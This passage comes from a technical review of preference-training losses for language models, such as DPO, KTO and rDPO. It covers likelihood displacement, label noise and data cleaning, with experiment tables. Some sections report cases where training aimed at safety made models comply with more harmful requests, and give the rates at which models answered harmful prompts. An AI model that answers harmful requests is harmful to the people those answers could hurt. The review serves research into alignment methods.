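| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | variants of No, but also yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | variants of Yes |
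| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

The variants differ from the preferred token only in capitals or a leading space, so the 96-point fall on Llama-3-8B is harmless. The harmful shifts came from pairs with similar meanings. Earlier work had attributed displacement to long answers, many training examples or the SFT stage. Here it occurred with one prompt and one-token answers, and Razin and colleagues saw similar results without SFT. Replacing DPO with IPO also gave similar results, as expected, since the two losses have the same gradient direction.

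### A similarity score for longer answers

For answers of many tokens, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings at every position. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the two sums, their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the gradient condition with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall in the preferred answer's probability. It is approximate because Razin and colleagues set the coefficient of every product of embeddings to 1, after finding that most were positive. In the exact expression, each coefficient is between −2 and 2.

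They checked the score on UltraFeedback by training models on five subsets of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. The higher a subset's score, the more displacement training caused, and in the lowest-scoring subsets the preferred answers became more probable. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement, although Pal and colleagues had suggested earlier in 2024 that it would.

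Length also affects the score. In current models, nearly all the products of hidden embeddings are positive, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to $H_w \cdot H_l$. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one. To avoid selecting by length, Razin and colleagues filtered the data with a length-normalised score.

### Refusals that turned into compliance

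The most serious measured harm comes from an attempt to make two models safer. Razin and colleagues started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. They sampled two answers from each model to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used PairRM to choose the preferred answer when both were of the same kind. They then trained the models on these pairs with DPO.

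Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. They fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, much like a choice between "No" and "Never". Choosing the winner at random in those pairs led to much the same outcome, so PairRM's rankings don't explain the result.

Three changes prevented the drop:

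- adding an SFT term to DPO on the same pairs
- keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores
- training on SORRY-Bench's own answers, which human raters had labelled and which came from a varied set of models

On Llama, the refusal rate was about 40 points higher with the added loss term than without it, and filtering did better still. Filtering also cut the training data twentyfold, which could explain why refusals didn't fall but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept.

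One result fits this explanation less well. Razin and colleagues also trained on only the pairs in which both answers were non-refusals, and refusals fell there too. If probability had simply moved from the preferred answers to answers with the opposite meaning, refusals should have risen. Displacement did occur in that run, but the contrast between "No" and "Never" can't fully explain where the probability went.

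### The squeezing effect

In 2024, Ren and Sutherland described another cause, the squeezing effect, which comes from the part of the update that lowers the rejected answer's probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 14% and 1%, and training lowers the last. The gradient lowers that token's logit by 0.99 times the step size and raises each of the others in proportion to its own probability. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 69%, 20%, 10% and 0.2%. The leading token gains about nine percentage points, mostly from the two middle tokens, which training was not meant to affect.

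When both answers are a single token, the chosen half of the update contains the same terms as the rejected half with the opposite sign, so they cancel. In longer answers they stop cancelling after the first token that differs, because the two continuations then have different contexts. From that point, only the downward push acts in the rejected answer's contexts, and it also affects other contexts through the shared parameters. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Yi Ren's thesis, traces how training on one example affects predictions on another for SFT, DPO and a reinforcement learning method.

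*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon. It proposes reducing it by switching to an optimiser that favours regions where small parameter changes barely alter the loss. But the two explanations predict different results in the one-token experiments. The preferred token was the most probable one from the start, so squeezing would have raised its probability, but its probability fell.

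Razin and colleagues attribute the fall to pairs whose answers resemble each other. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, instead finds squeezing when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", one to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO gives such a pair a small weight, but often not small enough to prevent squeezing. A developer who replaces near-identical pairs with very easy ones may therefore exchange one cause of displacement for the other.

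### DPO-Positive and the added SFT term

Pal and colleagues' remedy is DPO-Positive (DPOP), with a penalty that grows with the fall in the chosen answer's log-probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_w - \rho_l - \lambda \max(0, -\rho_w)\big]\Big)$$

In the example that opened this section, the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers are −2 and −4. With $\lambda = 5$, the bracket in the DPOP loss equals 2 − 10 = −8, and the loss is 1.17, well above its starting value of 0.693. While the chosen answer's probability is below its reference value, the update points along $(1+\lambda)\,g_w - g_l$, so raising the chosen answer gets six times the weight of lowering the rejected one. Once the chosen answer's probability is above its reference value, DPOP is the same as ordinary DPO. DPOP scored higher than DPO in Li's comparison, but the difference was inconclusive.

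An SFT term pulls on the chosen answer all the time. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, divide it by length:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

They sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from Llama-2-70B-Chat and paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. Tuning led them to set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\alpha$ to 1. They repeated the procedure on ARC-Challenge and MATH. The table covers one round of training.

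| Training | GSM8K (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

The term added 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH, both far outside sampling error. It also added 2 points on ARC-Challenge, but that gain is not far outside sampling error. Without the term, a separate SFT stage before DPO lowered the scores on GSM8K and MATH. When DPO already had the term, the SFT stage made no difference to the GSM8K score.

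Pang and colleagues also tracked the log-probabilities of the training solutions. On GSM8K, those of the chosen solutions fell under plain DPO, most sharply when it followed SFT, and rose with the added term. SFT alone raised the rejected solutions almost as much as the chosen ones, which may be why it scored 8 points below the combined loss. The added term must do more than prevent a fall in probability, because on MATH the chosen solutions' log-probabilities rose slightly under plain DPO and accuracy still did not change.

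Zhao et al. and Gorbatovski et al. found that an SFT term inside the preference loss tends to lower scores on chat data. This is probably because the chosen answer in a chat pair is only better than the rejected one, and the model may be able to improve on it, whereas a correct solution is worth making more probable. Pang et al. sampled nearly all their solutions from the model being trained, and they say it is unclear whether the term is needed when the answers come from elsewhere.

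Keeping the chosen answer probable does not guarantee that it becomes more probable than the rejected one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, examine pairs where the reference model gives the rejected answer the higher probability. If the chosen answer's log-probability rises from −40 to −39 and the rejected answer's falls from −36 to −38, the DPO loss drops from 0.693 to 0.554, but the rejected answer is still more probable. Yang and colleagues argue that training can stall there because the gradient weakens. That seems unlikely for a gap of this size, since the DPO gradient weight would still be 80% of its initial value when the two answers became equally probable. With an initial gap of 60, the weight would be under 1% at that point, but gaps that large often come from a difference in length, in which case the chosen answer does not need to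 become the more probable one.

### Pairs that differ only in their digits

If surface similarity were enough to cause displacement, pairs that differ by only a few characters would be the worst data. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) trained on such pairs in *PORT*. They split GSM8K solutions into steps and gave the model the question and the steps so far. The chosen answer was the correct next step, and the rejected answer was the same step with its digits replaced at random. For example, "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May" might be paired with "Natalia sold 32/4 = 19 clips in May". They used Falcon2-11B, which had already undergone SFT on the correct steps.

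| Training | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.66 |
| SFT | 55.43 |
| DPO | 58.91 |
| IPO | 56.40 |
| ORPO | 55.42 |
| KTO | 54.59 |

DPO improved on SFT by 3.5 points, so it can work even when the pairs are nearly identical. Lahlou and colleagues report accuracy but not the probabilities of the chosen steps, so those probabilities may have fallen without harming accuracy.

They conclude that DPO beats its variants even after extensive tuning of each, but the tuning was uneven. For DPO they searched over learning rates, training lengths, optimisers and $\beta$. For IPO and KTO they searched only over each method's own coefficient, using the learning rate and training length that suited DPO. For ORPO they tried three learning rates, $10^{-8}$, $8\times10^{-8}$ and $8\times10^{-6}$, which skips the range where Gorbatovski and colleagues later tuned it. The lowest did best, but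 a model hardly changes at that rate. Its score of 55.42% on 1,319 problems is the same number of correct answers as the SFT model's 55.43%, so the ORPO result is in effect a second measurement of the SFT model.

Lahlou and colleagues also chose settings by accuracy on the same GSM8K test problems they used for the final scores, which favours the loss whose settings were searched most widely. Even without that problem, DPO's 2.5-point lead over IPO would be weak evidence, because each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

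Changing the data moved DPO's score more than changing the loss did. Scores for the four losses span 4.3 points. DPO's score fell to 53.68% when Gemma-2B wrote the rejected steps and their digits were then scrambled, and to 50.11% when three worked examples preceded each training prompt.

### When a fall does no harm

Lowering the chosen answer's probability can also be correct. Suppose a reference model gives the chosen answer 20%, the rejected answer 20% and a third answer 60%, and the chosen and rejected answers have rewards of 1 and 0. If the third answer's reward is 2, the ideal RLHF model at $\beta = 1$ gives the chosen answer only 10.5%, because the third answer is better. If the third answer's reward is −2, the ideal model gives the chosen answer 66%. The preference pair and the ideal margin are the same in both cases, so the pair can't show whether the chosen answer's probability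 should fall or rise. Adding an SFT term in effect assumes that it should rise.

After SFT on the chosen answers, some fall is even unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument from the log-ratio. Averaged over answers sampled from the reference model, the log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

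which is never positive. If SFT has made the reference model write just like the chosen answers, any change at all must lower their log-probability on average, whatever the loss. A model can escape this on its training examples by memorising them, but not on fresh ones. The argument fits Pang and colleagues' finding that the chosen solutions fell most after SFT.

The developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron-4 added SFT terms to keep chosen answers probable. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, questioned whether that is necessary. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at six settings each. A reward model compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models. Win probability was highest when the held-out chosen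 answers had a middling log-likelihood. Runs with lower likelihood produced more varied text. Factual recall, however, improved as likelihood rose, as measured by scores on two sets of trivia questions.

This is good evidence that a high likelihood is not a goal in itself, but weaker evidence that lowering it helps. The likelihood of the chosen answers tends to fall as a model moves away from its reference, and earlier experiments found that win rates rise and then decline as that distance grows. Shi and colleagues may have found the same peak, plotted against likelihood instead of distance.

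They also looked for signs that the fall has gone too far. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens (a measure of how evenly probability is spread over them) first rose and then fell, often turning at about the same point as the win probability. They interpret this to mean that the chosen answers' tokens start out more probable than the alternatives, lose probability to reasonable ones and finally become less probable than unsuitable ones. Under the hinge loss the entropy kept rising, and the warning sign was a fall in the total probability of the top ten tokens. Adding an SFT term to DPO changed performance little unless it changed the likelihoods, and it could push them past the best point.

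Lowering the probability of answers can be useful in moderation, though APO-Down's many unreadable answers on OLMo 3 suggest that it can be overdone. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits DPO's update into its chosen and rejected halves and measures whether each moves the model towards good behaviour on related tasks outside the training data. Early in training, the chosen half moved the model towards good behaviour and the rejected half moved it away. Later this reversed, which suggests that lowering the probability of rejected answers is part of why DPO carries over to new tasks better than SFT does.

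## KTO and labels that are unpaired, unbalanced or wrong

A user who presses the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer judges that answer alone. DPO, IPO and SimPO need two answers to the same prompt, so a developer who has only single-answer ratings can't use them, however well they score on benchmarks. If the data contain pairs but some of the labels are wrong, a developer can use any of the losses, and researchers have designed several specifically for wrong labels.

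### How KTO learns from a single label

KTO compares an answer's log-ratio with a reference point $z_0$, the average log-ratio of mismatched prompts and answers. If the four mismatched pairs in a batch have log-ratios of 1.2, −0.4, 2.0 and 0.4, then $z_0$ is 0.8, and a good answer with a log-ratio of 3 is 2.2 above it. Raising every log-ratio by 2 also raises $z_0$ by 2, so the distance and the loss stay the same.

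The distance, $z$, then goes through the logistic function, which is flat at both ends. As a result, the weight of one example's update is

$$\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is $\lambda_D$ for a good answer and $\lambda_U$ for a bad one. This weight is largest at $z=0$ and shrinks on both sides. DPO's weight shrinks only when the model agrees with the label. When the model disagrees, it rises towards twice its initial value.

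The table shows the weight of a pair whose label the model contradicts, relative to the weight at margin 0, with $\beta$ and $\tau$ set to 0.1. For KTO, the pair becomes two examples that share the margin equally, and $z_0$ is set to zero.

| Loss | Margin −10 | Margin −30 | Margin −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| IPO | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| KTO | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

A strong contradiction may mean that the label is wrong, in which case ignoring the pair is right, or that the example is hard. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO can underfit because it ignores hard examples, and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more epochs.

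They tested the design by changing one part at a time on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback. Full KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K and 52.6% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Replacing $\sigma$ with $\log\sigma$, the function in DPO, lowered these scores to 42.5% and 43.2%. DPO itself scored 40.0% and 44.1%, so most of KTO's advantage in this experiment seems to come from the saturating function $\sigma$. Removing the reference point lowered each score by only about 4 points. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 problems and a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 4-point drop on GSM8K could be due to chance.

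### Nine good ratings for every bad one

Suppose a product has collected 9,000 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down ratings. With both weights at 1, the ratio $\lambda_D n_D / \lambda_U n_U$ is 9, far above the recommended range of 1 to 1.5. Keep $\lambda_D$ at 1, and the rule becomes

$$1 \le \frac{1 \times 9{,}000}{\lambda_U \times 1{,}000} \le 1.5$$

which puts $\lambda_U$ between 6 and 9. Ethayarajh and colleagues got their best results at a ratio of 4:3 on a mixture of three human-feedback datasets, which here means a $\lambda_U$ of 6.75. On UltraFeedback a ratio of 1:1 did best, which means 9.

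The ratio matters, but the rule is only approximate. On balanced data, raising $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 2 lowered GSM8K accuracy from 53.5% to 43.0%. But on BIG-Bench Hard, a ratio of 1.33 gave 45.4%, while 0.75, which is outside the recommended range, gave 50.6%.

Reweighting also magnifies mistakes in the smaller class. If users press the wrong button 2% of the time, 180 of 9,000 good answers get a thumbs-down and 20 of 1,000 bad ones get a thumbs-up. About 16% of the thumbs-down ratings are then wrong, and every thumbs-down counts six to nine times as much as a thumbs-up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends KTO both for a 90:10 split and for noisy labels, but data with both problems are harder to train on than data with only one.

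### The 2024 claim and later comparisons on pairs

Ethayarajh and colleagues claimed that KTO matches or exceeds DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even on paired data. They trained four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three Llama models (7, 13 and 30 billion), splitting each pair into one good and one bad example for KTO. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with those that SFT would have used as targets.

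KTO and DPO performed about equally well after an SFT stage. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. DPO without SFT also produced much longer answers and sometimes invented whole conversations, while KTO kept the length roughly constant. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO did about as well without SFT as with it.

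The KTO paper tested whether KTO was benefiting from paired data by discarding up to 90% of the good answers before training Llama 7B. With $\lambda_D = 13.33$ and $\lambda_U = 1$, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs. DPO was a weak baseline here, because in the paper's earlier tests preference training had given almost no gain over SFT at that model size.

A test on Mistral 7B and a public set of human-rated conversations, OpenAssistant, is more informative. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

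| Training | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge (%) | Win rate, human judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 60.0 ± 3.7 | 62.1 ± 5.7 |
| KTO on all the answers | 65.2 ± 3.6 | 72.9 ± 5.3 |
| KTO on one answer per prompt | 63.1 ± 3.6 | – |

Keeping only one answer per prompt removed every pair and 72% of the data, yet KTO's win rate fell by only 2 points. This is good evidence that KTO can learn without pairs. Its lead over DPO is less certain, because it was significant when humans judged 214 comparisons but not when GPT-4 was the judge.

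Later comparisons on equal data don't support the stronger claim. KTO scored below DPO on length-controlled win rate in all four of Meng and colleagues' settings and on GSM8K in Lahlou and colleagues' test. It matched DPO only in the comparison of twenty untuned variants. APO-Zero, a method closely related to KTO, scored below DPO in the tuned comparison on the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

Some of these results may understate KTO's performance. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that its best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's, and recommend $5\times10^{-6}$ for models of about 8 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues tried no rate above $10^{-6}$, and Lahlou and colleagues gave KTO the learning rate that suited DPO. The original comparison also used DPO's customary learning rate for every loss, and it kept DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, although later searches on UltraFeedback found that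 much smaller values worked better. Neither set of experiments therefore shows which loss is better on paired data when both are well tuned.

### When every label agrees

Azar and colleagues designed IPO because unanimous labels remove DPO's restraint. Suppose a share $p$ of the labels on a pair favours the first answer. The average DPO loss is then

$$-p \log \sigma(\beta m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\beta m)$$

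which is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = p$, or $m = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the best margin is 4.1 if 60% of the labels agree, 13.9 at 80% and 46 at 99%. At 100% there is no best margin, whatever the value of $\beta$. IPO's best margin is $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$. With $\tau = 0.1$ that is 1, 3, 4.9 and 5 for the same four shares. In a short run DPO's problem is milder than the formula suggests, because its weight is already small at a margin of 40.

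Equal-weight KTO has no finite best margin, even when people disagree. If 51% prefer the first answer, KTO's loss keeps falling as the model makes that answer more likely relative to the other, although the updates get smaller. Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as an advantage. They prove that the ideal DPO model can still favour the answer that most people rejected, while a KTO update always moves towards the majority's choice. For example, if 60% of people prefer an answer that has a 1% probability under the reference model, and a single alternative has the other 99%, the ideal DPO model at $\beta = 0.1$ would give the preferred answer a probability of only 37%.

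But DPO also moves towards the majority here, from 1% to 37%, so the theorem compares where DPO stops with the direction in which KTO moves. Whether stopping there is a fault depends on why the labels conflict. The model should give the majority's answer if the other 40% of labels are careless mistakes, but if 40% of people really prefer the other answer, removing it makes the model worse for them. Ethayarajh and colleagues raise this concern themselves.

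### Two corrections for mistaken labels

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats each label as wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, showed that this correction is biased and proposed robust DPO (rDPO) instead. With $L(m) = -\log\sigma(\beta m)$, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) + \varepsilon\,L(-m)$$

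$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

cDPO adds a fraction of the loss for the reversed label, and rDPO subtracts it. On the invented pair with a margin of 5, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the cDPO loss is 0.574 and the rDPO loss 0.307, compared with 0.474 for DPO.

The subtraction makes rDPO unbiased, meaning that if each label flips at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the average rDPO loss on the noisy labels equals the DPO loss on the original ones. Apart from the factor $\beta$, a pair's weight is $\sigma(-\beta m)$ under DPO, $\sigma(-\beta m) - \varepsilon$ under cDPO and $\sigma(-\beta m) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ under rDPO. The cDPO weight turns negative once the margin is large enough, so cDPO then reduces the margin, much as IPO does. The rDPO weight is always positive, so rDPO keeps increasing the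 margin however large it gets.

To see the effect on the finished model, suppose everyone prefers the same answer but random errors flip some of the labels. The table gives the margin that minimises each loss, with $\varepsilon$ set to the true flip rate and $\beta$ and $\tau$ both set to 0.1.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no limit | 13.9 | 4.1 |
| cDPO | no limit | 7.5 | 0.8 |
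| IPO | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| rDPO | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| KTO, equal weights | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Every margin in the table is positive, so with enough data each loss still learns the right order as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Flipped labels shrink DPO's margins, and cDPO shrinks them further. rDPO reverses the shrinkage but brings back the unlimited margins that IPO was meant to prevent. Overconfident training and flipped labels therefore need opposite corrections. A smaller $\beta$ would also enlarge DPO's margins, so if the methods are compared at only one $\beta$, rDPO may show a gain that DPO could get from tuning.

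The correction can't restore the information that flipped labels destroy. Under Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, rDPO with a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They labelled 10,000 pairs with a sentiment classifier, flipped 40% of the labels, and scored the resulting reviews with the same classifier.

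| Loss | Mean reward, 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

cDPO and IPO, the two losses with the smallest ideal margins, did worst. This contradicts the advice in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, which calls IPO more robust to noise because a mislabelled pair has bounded influence. In fact IPO's weight on a contradicted pair grows without limit, as the first table in this section shows, and only its small target margin keeps pairs from getting that far. But the task is easy, 40% is close to random labelling, and DPO's fall to 0.72 and recovery suggest that a single run is unreliable.

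The order was the same on Anthropic's dialogue data, where the true error rate is unknown. With Llama-2-7B and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the improvement in win rate over SFT was 51.2% for rDPO, 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. That $\varepsilon$ was chosen because it suited rDPO, and was then used for cDPO as well.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has more careful measurements, averaged over several runs. The table gives win rates against a DPO model trained for two epochs on clean labels, so 50% means no loss of quality.

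| Training | Clean labels (%) | Fewest flips (%) | More flips (%) | Most flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1 epoch | 37.8 | 33.6 | 30.1 | 26.4 |
| cDPO, 1 epoch | – | 32.7 | 29.5 | 25.7 |
| rDPO, 1 epoch | – | 34.1 | 30.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO, 2 epochs | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO, 2 epochs | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO, 2 epochs | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |

After one epoch, the three losses perform within about a point of each other. After two, rDPO leads DPO by 3.5 to 5.5 points and cDPO trails DPO by 2 to 5. This fits the theory, since the three losses start with updates in the same direction and diverge as the margins grow. Under DPO, the second epoch adds 8 to 12 points, more than switching to rDPO does.

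The flip rate is known in some private data collection, where a system flips each person's answer with a fixed probability before storing it, so that no stored label reveals what that person chose. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) found that rDPO outperformed DPO on such labels, and also when the researchers flipped about 27% of labels that needed no protection. They suggest that the added noise reduces overoptimisation. If so, rDPO's lead doesn't come only from correcting wrong labels.

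Another approach is to adjust the target margin for each pair. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) does this for SimPO. In tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct with randomly flipped labels, it reports better results than SimPO with rDPO's correction.

### Removing bad pairs instead of changing the loss

Real labelling errors are not random flips at a constant rate. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. The most consistent method removed every pair for which more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected answer above the chosen one. Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B with DPO and seven other losses on four datasets, before and after this cleaning. Each cell in the table gives the mean score from a separate reward model, first without cleaning and then with it. AOT (alignment via optimal transport) is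 a loss that compares whole distributions of scores.

| Loss | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.00 → 7.29 | 4.11 → 4.25 | 6.32 → 8.48 | 6.51 → 6.83 |
| CPO | 5.31 → 6.20 | 3.48 → 3.82 | 3.57 → 4.45 | 6.92 → 4.31 |
| SLiC | 5.48 → 6.77 | 3.70 → 3.90 | 5.70 → 6.88 | 6.06 → 6.29 |
| KTO | 4.69 → 5.05 | 3.75 → 3.78 | 3.83 → 3.37 | 6.19 → 6.26 |
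| AOT | 4.88 → 6.19 | 3.72 → 3.87 | 6.09 → 7.60 | 5.85 → 6.24 |
| IPO | 5.57 → 6.50 | 3.42 → 3.72 | 4.81 → 7.21 | 6.58 → 6.76 |
| rDPO | 4.24 → 5.39 | 3.66 → 3.79 | 4.90 → 6.04 | 5.81 → 6.16 |
| ORPO | 4.84 → 5.15 | 4.04 → 6.51 | 5.18 → 5.47 | 6.86 → 7.09 |

Cleaning raised the score in all but two of the 32 cases, CPO on HelpSteer2 and KTO on PKU-SafeRLHF. Yeh and Li also report that the model trained on cleaned data won or tied more than 50% of the GPT-4o comparisons in all 32 cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two equally good models would also pass 50% when ties count as successes. The reward scores are also biased, since a reward model is likely to give high scores to data that other reward models selected.

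KTO and rDPO, the two losses designed or recommended for noisy labels, scored below DPO on all four datasets before cleaning. Even after cleaning, they scored below DPO trained on the uncleaned data. The experiment was designed to compare cleaning methods, so differences in tuning may explain part of these gaps, but the results give no reason to choose either loss for a noisy dataset.

The effect of cleaning depends somewhat on the loss. KTO's average over the four datasets did not change with this cleaning method. For KTO and rDPO, Yeh and Li found that keeping the prompts with the most complex instructions generally worked better, which they attribute to the losses' robustness to wrong labels. Robustness might explain why KTO gained little, but if so, KTO should have scored better than DPO before cleaning. Removing suspect pairs did improve rDPO's results on every dataset.

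Reversing the suspect labels worked much worse than removing the pairs. With DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, the original data gave a score of 6.32, removal 8.48 and reversal 3.18. If the suspect pairs had only been mislabelled, reversal should have helped. Yeh and Li inspected 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many vague prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. A loss that corrects for flipped labels can't help with such prompts, because neither answer teaches the model much.

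### Which data justify another loss

The case for KTO is strongest when each prompt has only one rated answer, because pairwise losses can't be used and KTO lost little performance when Ethayarajh and colleagues removed every pair from the training data. An imbalance between good and bad answers strengthens the case only if it leaves some answers unpaired, since complete pairs contain equal numbers of each. The evidence doesn't justify replacing DPO with KTO when all the answers are paired.

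For wrong labels, the evidence supports using rDPO when the flips are random, their rate is known and training lasts long enough for the margins to grow. Developers rarely know the flip rate for ordinary human or AI labels, and in that case the evidence better supports keeping DPO and removing the doubtful pairs. cDPO performed worse than plain DPO in each of the flipped-label experiments. IPO is still useful when labels are unanimous and training is long, but it protects against excessive margins rather than wrong labels.

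## Safety, factuality and diversity outside the training data

Models trained with different losses can behave similarly on prompts like those in their training data but very differently on others. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmful requests. On requests from the same dataset as the training data, their DPO model gave a harmful answer 1.5% of the time and their KTO model 4.0%. On requests from another dataset, the figures were 2.4% and 34.3%.

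### Harmful requests from new sources

Janiak and colleagues started with LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model that had learned during SFT to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They trained it for five epochs on about 9,700 ordinary instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset and 10,800 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, each pairing a safe and an unsafe answer to a risky question. They used DPO, KTO, ORPO and, for comparison, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used in RLHF.

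The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully, as judged by Llama-3.1-70B. The models sampled tokens at temperature 1.0, which leaves their probabilities unmodified.

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails (new) | DataAdvisor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
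| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |

Sampling error can't explain these gaps, since the standard errors on the new datasets are below 2 points. The judge probably didn't cause them either, because it agreed with human annotators in 98.4% of the safety cases they checked.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO generalised badly because of its SFT term. KTO has no SFT term but did nearly as badly on DataAdvisor, so there must be at least one other cause. Unequal tuning is a good candidate. The appendix lists a single setting for each offline loss, and the group tuned only PPO's KL penalty. DPO and KTO had the same learning rate, but $\beta$ was 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for KTO.

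That makes KTO stop much earlier. Suppose training has moved the log-ratios of both answers in a pair by 10 in the right direction, and KTO's reference point is zero. KTO's weight on the two answers has then fallen to about 3% of its initial value, while DPO's has fallen to 24%. Stopping early here keeps KTO close to the starting model, which complied with nine in ten of the DataAdvisor requests. A smaller $\beta$ for KTO might have closed much of its gap to DPO, but nobody has tried it in this set-up.

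The age of the model also matters. A current chat model already refuses most harmful requests, so a loss that changes it little would leave it fairly safe. The data used late in pretraining can also affect the outcome. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two models with matched SFT, one trained on ordinary web text late in pretraining and the other on safety-related text. DPO on general chat preferences cut the first model's refusals of harmful requests by 9.1 points and the second's by 6.8.

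### Factuality and the length of answers

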